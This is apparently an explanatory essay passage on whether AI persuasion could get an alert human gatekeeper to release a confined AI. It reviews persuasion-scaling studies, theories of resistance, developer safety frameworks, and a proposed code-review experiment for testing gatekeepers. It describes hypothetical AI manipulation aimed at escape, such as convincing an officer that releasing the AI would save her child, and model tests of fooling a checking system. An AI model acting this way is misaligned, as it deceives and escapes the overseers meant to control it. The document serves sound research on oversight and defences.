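Early evidence suggested that larger models would be only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested 720 messages by 24 language models on 25,982 people. The best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and a model that already does both has little to gain from doing them better.

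Those were single messages, which cannot answer a reader's objections. The *Science* study found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more so. Part of the limit seen in 2024 therefore came from the format. Fifteen-minute conversations may have their own limit, which an AI could exceed if it had weeks to talk or could act outside the conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI agents may be better at manipulation because they can do research, buy things and deal with third parties.

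In the Science study, larger models were somewhat more persuasive in conversation. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its average effect. At that rate, a gain of 10 points would require about two million times as much computing power. But among models that companies had refined with their own methods, the researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness.

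Refinement after the initial training often mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect, as much as the trend predicts from more than a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Using its choices raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models.

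Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models, released in 2025, on 19,145 people. They measured the share of people who supported the model's side, so their figures can't be compared with shifts on an opinion scale. On a question about immigration, conversations with four of the models raised support by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found that Claude 3.5 was about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability have made AI substantially more persuasive.

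Greater general capability since Claude 3.5 is a reasonable explanation, but probably only a partial one. In the second of the two experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support by 18.7 points and Grok 4 by 11.8, though both were leading models released within a few months of each other. Telling the models to concentrate on information slightly helped Claude and Grok, but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. A strategy that worked for one model may therefore not work for the next.

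Steady trends in average opinion could also hide a sudden improvement in targeted persuasion. To win Moore's game when the program's preferences were hidden, a persuader had to find out what the program knew, find out what it wanted, choose the right facts and withhold the others. If these four steps are independent, a persuader that gets each one right half the time wins about 6% of games, and one that gets each right 90% of the time wins about 66%. Moderate progress in each skill could therefore turn a persuader that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds.

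The label "superpersuasion" can obscure the difference between outperforming other persuaders and overcoming a particular target's resistance. In *Import AI 414*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark used the heading "Superpersuasion is here" for the experiment in which Claude swayed quiz takers more than human persuaders did. He also noted that Claude's influence declined as the quiz went on. Neither that experiment nor the one with champion debaters tested whether any persuader could move someone determined to refuse.

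### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Each gatekeeper has a ceiling, the highest probability of release that any conversation open to the AI could produce. Greater capability helps an AI find a conversation that comes close to the ceiling, but it cannot raise the ceiling. The third premise of the escape argument is that the gatekeeper's ceiling is high. Results on larger models mostly concern the fourth premise, that the AI can find the right conversation.

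Yudkowsky and Bostrom both compare people to insecure computer systems. Programmers can't list all the flaws in a large program just by thinking about it, and they often learn of one only when an attacker uses it. Nobody designed the human brain to withstand a speaker that could model it in detail, and nobody has tested it against one. The officer may believe that nothing could persuade her, but she can judge only the arguments she has thought of.

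This is a good reason to distrust her certainty, but it does not show that some conversation would persuade her, because an undiscovered flaw is only a possibility. The AI-box games provide some evidence that one could, since gatekeepers who expected to refuse released the AI, though only in a game.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier is much more optimistic about people's ability to resist persuasion. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people would have stopped listening if communication had regularly harmed the listener, so evolution must have given them ways to check what they hear. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means them well. He calls this open vigilance because it lets people accept useful information as well as reject harmful claims. In his view, propaganda and advertising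 mostly fail when they go against what their audience already believes or wants.

Mercier also doubts that a clever speaker can overwhelm these defences. He argues that people who cannot evaluate a message properly tend to become more stubborn, not more gullible. If he is right, an AI that confused the officer would be more likely to make her refuse. The gatekeeper who lost to pinkgothic is a possible counterexample, since by pinkgothic's account he was confused when he let the AI out. However, he had no real danger to guard against.

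The experiment by Moore and colleagues offers some support for Mercier. People with assigned preferences never made a worse choice than the rational program would have made from the same conversation, and in 19% of games they made a better one. But their average bonus was only nine cents, although they could earn $1 for each game in which they made the best possible choice. One likely reason is that persuaders withheld the facts that would have led them to that choice, so they could reason sensibly about everything they heard and still choose badly.

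Vigilance may also work less well against an AI because people developed these checks by dealing with other people. An AI can imitate goodwill with almost no effort, and the officer may have no earlier beliefs to help her judge a new kind of system. The AI could also try to change what she thinks is in her interest, for example by convincing her that releasing it would save her child. Mercier's theory suggests that she would be suspicious of such a convenient claim from a speaker with an obvious motive. He and Yudkowsky would disagree mainly about whether she would stay suspicious if she could not answer the AI's argument.

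Opinion experiments cannot settle the disagreement between Mercier and Yudkowsky. Participants lose nothing by changing their rating of a housing policy, so Mercier can accept that they are easily persuaded and still expect a guard to resist. Even if a guard would resist today's models, Yudkowsky can still expect a far more capable model to succeed.

### A listener who can stop, wait and consult

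Some critics of the AI-box game put less weight on the gatekeeper's strength of mind and argue that any speaker can achieve less when the listener can walk away, take a few days and ask other people. Even a very intelligent AI cannot answer a colleague it has no way to reach or make the gatekeeper read faster. Security engineers similarly protect programs with unknown flaws by restricting what outsiders can send.

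Delay helps most when persuasion wears off. Suppose a conversation has a 30% chance of convincing the officer, and 80% of people convinced this way change their minds within three days. Requiring her to confirm her decision after three days without contact with the AI would reduce the risk of release to 6%. A delay would help much less against a lasting change of belief, or against a persuader as patient as Jia Tan, who spent more than a year earning a maintainer's trust.

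People also have to use their freedom to leave for it to protect them. Participants in the Science study could have left after two exchanges with the same pay, but they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. They probably found the conversation interesting and had no reason to fear it. The officer would have reason to fear it, but an AI might persuade her that people will die while she waits. A lock that automatically delayed every release by three days would still work even if she wanted to skip the wait, provided she could not override it.

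These restrictions should weaken a persuader that relies on giving people a lot of information. Holding the AI to human length and speed cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and its effect by 4.2 points. If the number of claims explains that difference, each doubling of claims adds about 2.6 points. Another 10 points would then require roughly 540 claims, or about 26,000 words at the AI's usual rate. The officer would need nearly two hours to read that much and could refuse.

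An alert gatekeeper can also disregard claims she has not checked. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to depend on listeners accepting information without verifying it.

It is less clear that time to reflect would undo the effect of reading so much. After five to ten months, the AI kept 14% of its effect and human persuaders kept 5% of theirs, so the AI's effect lasted at least as well. It should have faded faster if the AI had won by rushing people past their objections. Some participants may have remembered an argument that still seemed good to them later, and a waiting period would not protect the officer from an argument like that.

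A far more capable AI might not need to say much. If it could identify the one consideration that would move the officer, it could make its case within a fifty-word limit. Each message would then depend more on knowing her well, so the limit would work best if the AI also had no access to information about her and she did not answer its questions about herself.

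## Why alert gatekeepers are rarely tested, and what a test would need

Alert gatekeepers are missing from the experiments on AI persuasion mainly because they are hard to recruit and even harder to put in a realistic position.

### Finding the people and giving them something to lose

Researchers can recruit thousands of adults through a website within weeks, at about £12 an hour, but few people are qualified to guard an advanced AI, and most of them have demanding jobs. If each charged £100 an hour for a ten-hour test, 300 of them would cost £300,000. Researchers could not easily use them again, since they would know what to expect. Those who agree to take part may also be more curious or confident than their colleagues.

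A real gatekeeper's mistake could be disastrous, and experimenters may not recreate those stakes. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment. They used small stakes that only appeared real, such as asking participants to give up part of a bonus for a charity or a food supplement that did not exist, and explained the deception afterwards. A £50 penalty for a wrong approval would make a professional more careful, but a real gatekeeper has a much stronger reason to refuse.

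Testing people without telling them would make the stakes seem real, but it would also mean testing them without their consent. Researchers at the University of Minnesota did this when they sent deliberately flawed code changes to Linux developers to see whether reviewers would notice. In 2021 the project banned contributions from the university.

Participants who know they are in an experiment also know that nothing dangerous will get out. Some may approve a release out of curiosity, as players of the AI-box game may have done. Others may be more suspicious than they would be at work, because they have joined a study of persuasion and only have to stay alert for an afternoon. The measured failure rate could therefore be too high or too low.

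Persuasion that takes months is even harder to study. Jia Tan took about 14 months to gain direct access to XZ Utils. An experiment of that length would lose participants, and its results would be out of date by the time it ended. One that started with GPT-5 in August 2025 would have ended after OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 Astra.

### How many refusals are enough

Suppose each gatekeeper independently has a probability *f* of giving way. The chance that *n* of them all refuse is (1 − *f*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* refusals, at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for *f*:

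*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Gatekeepers tested, all of whom refuse | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Even if 20 gatekeepers in a row refuse, the true rate of giving way could still be about one in seven. Ruling out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 refusals with no failures. If one person gives way, researchers need 473 participants to support the same conclusion.

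Even good gatekeepers would often not get through such a test without a failure. If their true failure rate were 0.5%, half the limit, at least one of the 299 would still give way 78% of the time. Researchers who expect a rate close to the limit would therefore need to test many more than 299.

A sample of 299 people is small for opinion research. The Science study of 19 language models had 76,977. But these 299 are hard to recruit because they all have to be professionals, whereas a study of average opinion can use almost anyone. Nearly every participant in an opinion study also adds useful information, because even a two-point shift helps to estimate the mean. A gatekeeper's refusal shows only that she did not give way this time, not how close she came.

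Testing the same gatekeepers repeatedly only partly makes up for recruiting fewer of them. Twenty gatekeepers who each face 15 attempts produce 300 decisions, but someone who refuses once is likely to refuse again. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.5, the 300 decisions provide only about as much information as 38 independent ones. Even if all 300 were refusals, a failure rate of nearly 8% would then remain plausible.

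A small test is much better at revealing a serious weakness than at proving safety. If 30% of gatekeepers could be persuaded, the chance that twenty would all refuse is less than one in a thousand. Nobody knows whether the true rate for today's models is nearer 30% or 0.3%, so a test with twenty professionals would be worth running. The result would apply only to similar professionals facing the same persuader.

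### Why neither field has run the test

Social scientists know how to run experiments with human participants, but those who study persuasion mostly want to explain elections, health choices or false beliefs. For those subjects, it makes sense to measure attitudes in a sample of the public.

Safety researchers care more about confinement, but they mostly test for technical failures, such as a model hiding a flaw in code or breaking out of an isolated computer. They can repeat these tests thousands of times without recruiting anyone. To test gatekeepers, they would have to recruit participants, get ethical approval and wait weeks for a result, which is hard for a laboratory about to release a model.

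Levy, Yang and Pelrine identify this gap between the fields in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation FAR.AI. Eight researchers they surveyed disagreed about how effective such persuasion would be.

### What AI developers measure

The largest developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It graded each category from low to critical. At the critical level for persuasion, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, which comes close to describing an AI that could persuade an alert gatekeeper.

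On 15 April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now covers three other areas. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion by other means, including its rules for model behaviour and its limits on political campaigning. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

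The new framework gives priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A gradual shift in public opinion fits the last criterion poorly, because opponents have time to answer and opinions can shift back. But a release signed by an officer could take effect at once and be impossible to reverse. The case for removing mass persuasion from the framework is therefore much stronger than for removing targeted persuasion, but one category covered both.

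In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version as the one in force. The company updated its behaviour rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the new version lists honesty and human agency among its five core values, and that OpenAI admits its current models do not fully follow it. Such rules may make a model less likely to try to manipulate people, but they do not measure how many people it would persuade if it did.

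Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, which it calls exploratory. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets it at the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in severe harm. Google DeepMind still listed this version as its latest in late July 2026.

The threshold concerns people who misuse a model to cause large-scale harm, so it is mainly about persuading a public. Google DeepMind argues against very costly security for such models partly because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. Neither reason applies to a gatekeeper whose approval takes effect immediately.

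The framework deals separately with models that might undermine human control, assessing their stealth and their awareness of their own situation. In one stealth test, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model plays a customer-support agent that can work faster by breaking rules, as long as a separate checking system does not catch it. The model has to fool software, so no person has to decide whether to trust it.

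To test Gemini 3 Pro against the manipulation threshold, Google DeepMind recruited 610 people in Britain through Prolific. Some talked with a chatbot that had been told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. On most measures, the chatbot changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did, but no more than the previous model had. The results did not come near the level that would have raised an alert.

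Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended this method to nine studies with 10,101 online participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two invented investment funds, or chose between two invented supplements. The AI was most effective on finance and least on health. Without instructions to use manipulative tactics, it did worse than the flashcards at strengthening people's existing preferences about supplements.

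Flashcards were a demanding comparison because they also argued for one side, though they could not answer questions. They were unusually persuasive in the health studies, perhaps because participants believed they were reading reviews from other users. This may partly explain the AI's low score on health. Either way, Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results in one domain do not predict results in another. A developer that wants to know whether a model could persuade a network engineer would have to test it on network engineers.

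They also found that counting manipulative tactics is a poor substitute for measuring persuasion. In the policy studies, telling the model to use such tactics raised the share of its replies that contained at least one from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not detectably increase the number of people persuaded. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less persuasion. A monitor that searched the officer's conversations for such appeals might therefore miss the messages most likely to work.

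King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the research, that the results do not necessarily predict behaviour outside the laboratory. The company is looking for ethical ways to study higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, in which people may be easier to influence. Such studies would help protect vulnerable users, but they would direct research away from people chosen for their resistance.

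Anthropic has considered particular employees as targets. According to Levy and colleagues, its 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 mentions social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) as a possible factor in several routes to harm. That does not show how likely an employee is to be tricked. Anthropic's replays of the myNetwork attack don't show this either, since no maintainer took part. The company's 2024 persuasion research measured how far written arguments changed readers' opinions, so it concerned a public rather than one gatekeeper.

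Outside researchers have also tested Claude's willingness to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025 Claude 4 Opus and three models from other companies nearly always tried to persuade on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and that GPT and Claude models have since improved. Like the replays, this test measures how the models behave, not how well anyone resists them.

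### A test that researchers could run

Reviewing code is a suitable task because many professionals do it and researchers can plant flaws whose effects they know. Each participant could review twelve proposed changes to a realistic copy of a software project over six weeks. Nine would be useful and harmless, and three would contain a hidden flaw. A persuader trying to get every change accepted would discuss each one with the reviewer by text. The changes would stay in the copy and never reach the real project.

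Reviewers would know that some requests were malicious and that the persuader might lie. They would earn £50 for refusing a harmful change and £10 for approving a harmless one. Since a quarter of the changes would be harmful, refusing every request would earn an average of £12.50 per request (0.25 × £50), and approving every request would earn £7.50 (0.75 × £10). Reviewers would therefore do better to refuse unless they had good evidence that a change was safe, which is roughly the attitude an alert gatekeeper should have. They would still have a reason to listen and check, because judging every request correctly would earn an average of £20.

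A test would need to include harmless requests so that researchers can see whether a reviewer who resists persuasion can still do the job. Otherwise, a perfect record of refusals would show only that the reviewers had decided to say no. Researchers could also order another group to refuse every change, and pay them only for doing so. Any approval in that group would mean that a conversation had led someone to break a clear order, as the strongest version of the escape argument requires.

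| Feature | Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals in their own field | Programmers who specialise in something else | Expertise in the subject |
| Warning | The same task with no mention of malicious requests | Forewarning |
| Payment for correct refusals | A flat fee | Motivation to refuse |
| Harmless requests | Orders to refuse everything | Judging well as opposed to holding firm |
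| Repeated contact | A new persuader for each request | Trust or fatigue built up over time |
| Human persuader | An AI with the same information and goal | What the AI adds |
| No persuader | A short written description of the change | Mistakes that persuasion did not cause |

A test needs a group without a persuader because reviewers sometimes miss flaws that nobody has defended. Suppose reviewers approve 6% of harmful changes based on a written description, 9% after talking with a human persuader and 15% after talking with an AI. Persuasion by the AI then accounts for 9 of the 15 percentage points, and a human could have produced 3 of those 9. The human persuaders should be skilled, like the security consultants whom companies hire to try to trick their staff.

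Running every comparison at once would require too many people. Researchers need about 60 reviewers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 30%, if each reviewer makes one decision. To distinguish 1% from 3%, they need about 770 per group. A sensible first study would warn and pay all its reviewers and compare only three groups, facing the AI, the human persuader or the written description, which takes about 180 people. If hardly anyone gave way, a second study could remove the warning or the payment to show which had mattered.

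Companies could make a later version more realistic by planting test requests in their employees' ordinary work. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether screeners notice. Employees would agree beforehand to occasional tests but wouldn't know which requests were tests, so they would have to treat every request as real. If an employee approved a test request, an automatic block would stop it from taking effect. The company would collect results year after year at little extra cost. It would have to promise not to punish employees who failed, or few would agree to take part.

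Neither version would test everything a confined AI might do. An ethics committee should not let a persuader threaten a reviewer's family or exploit her medical records, and six weeks is too short to build the kind of trust that Jia Tan did. The reviewers would also be judging code with a flaw that the experimenters know about and that careful work can reveal. An officer deciding whether an advanced AI is safe to release may have no such flaw to find, and nobody could know beforehand whether her decision was right.

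Researchers would also have to repeat the test as models improve, because the refusal rate against one persuader is weak evidence of the rate against a much better one. They would need new reviewers each time, since past participants would have had six weeks of practice that most gatekeepers lack.
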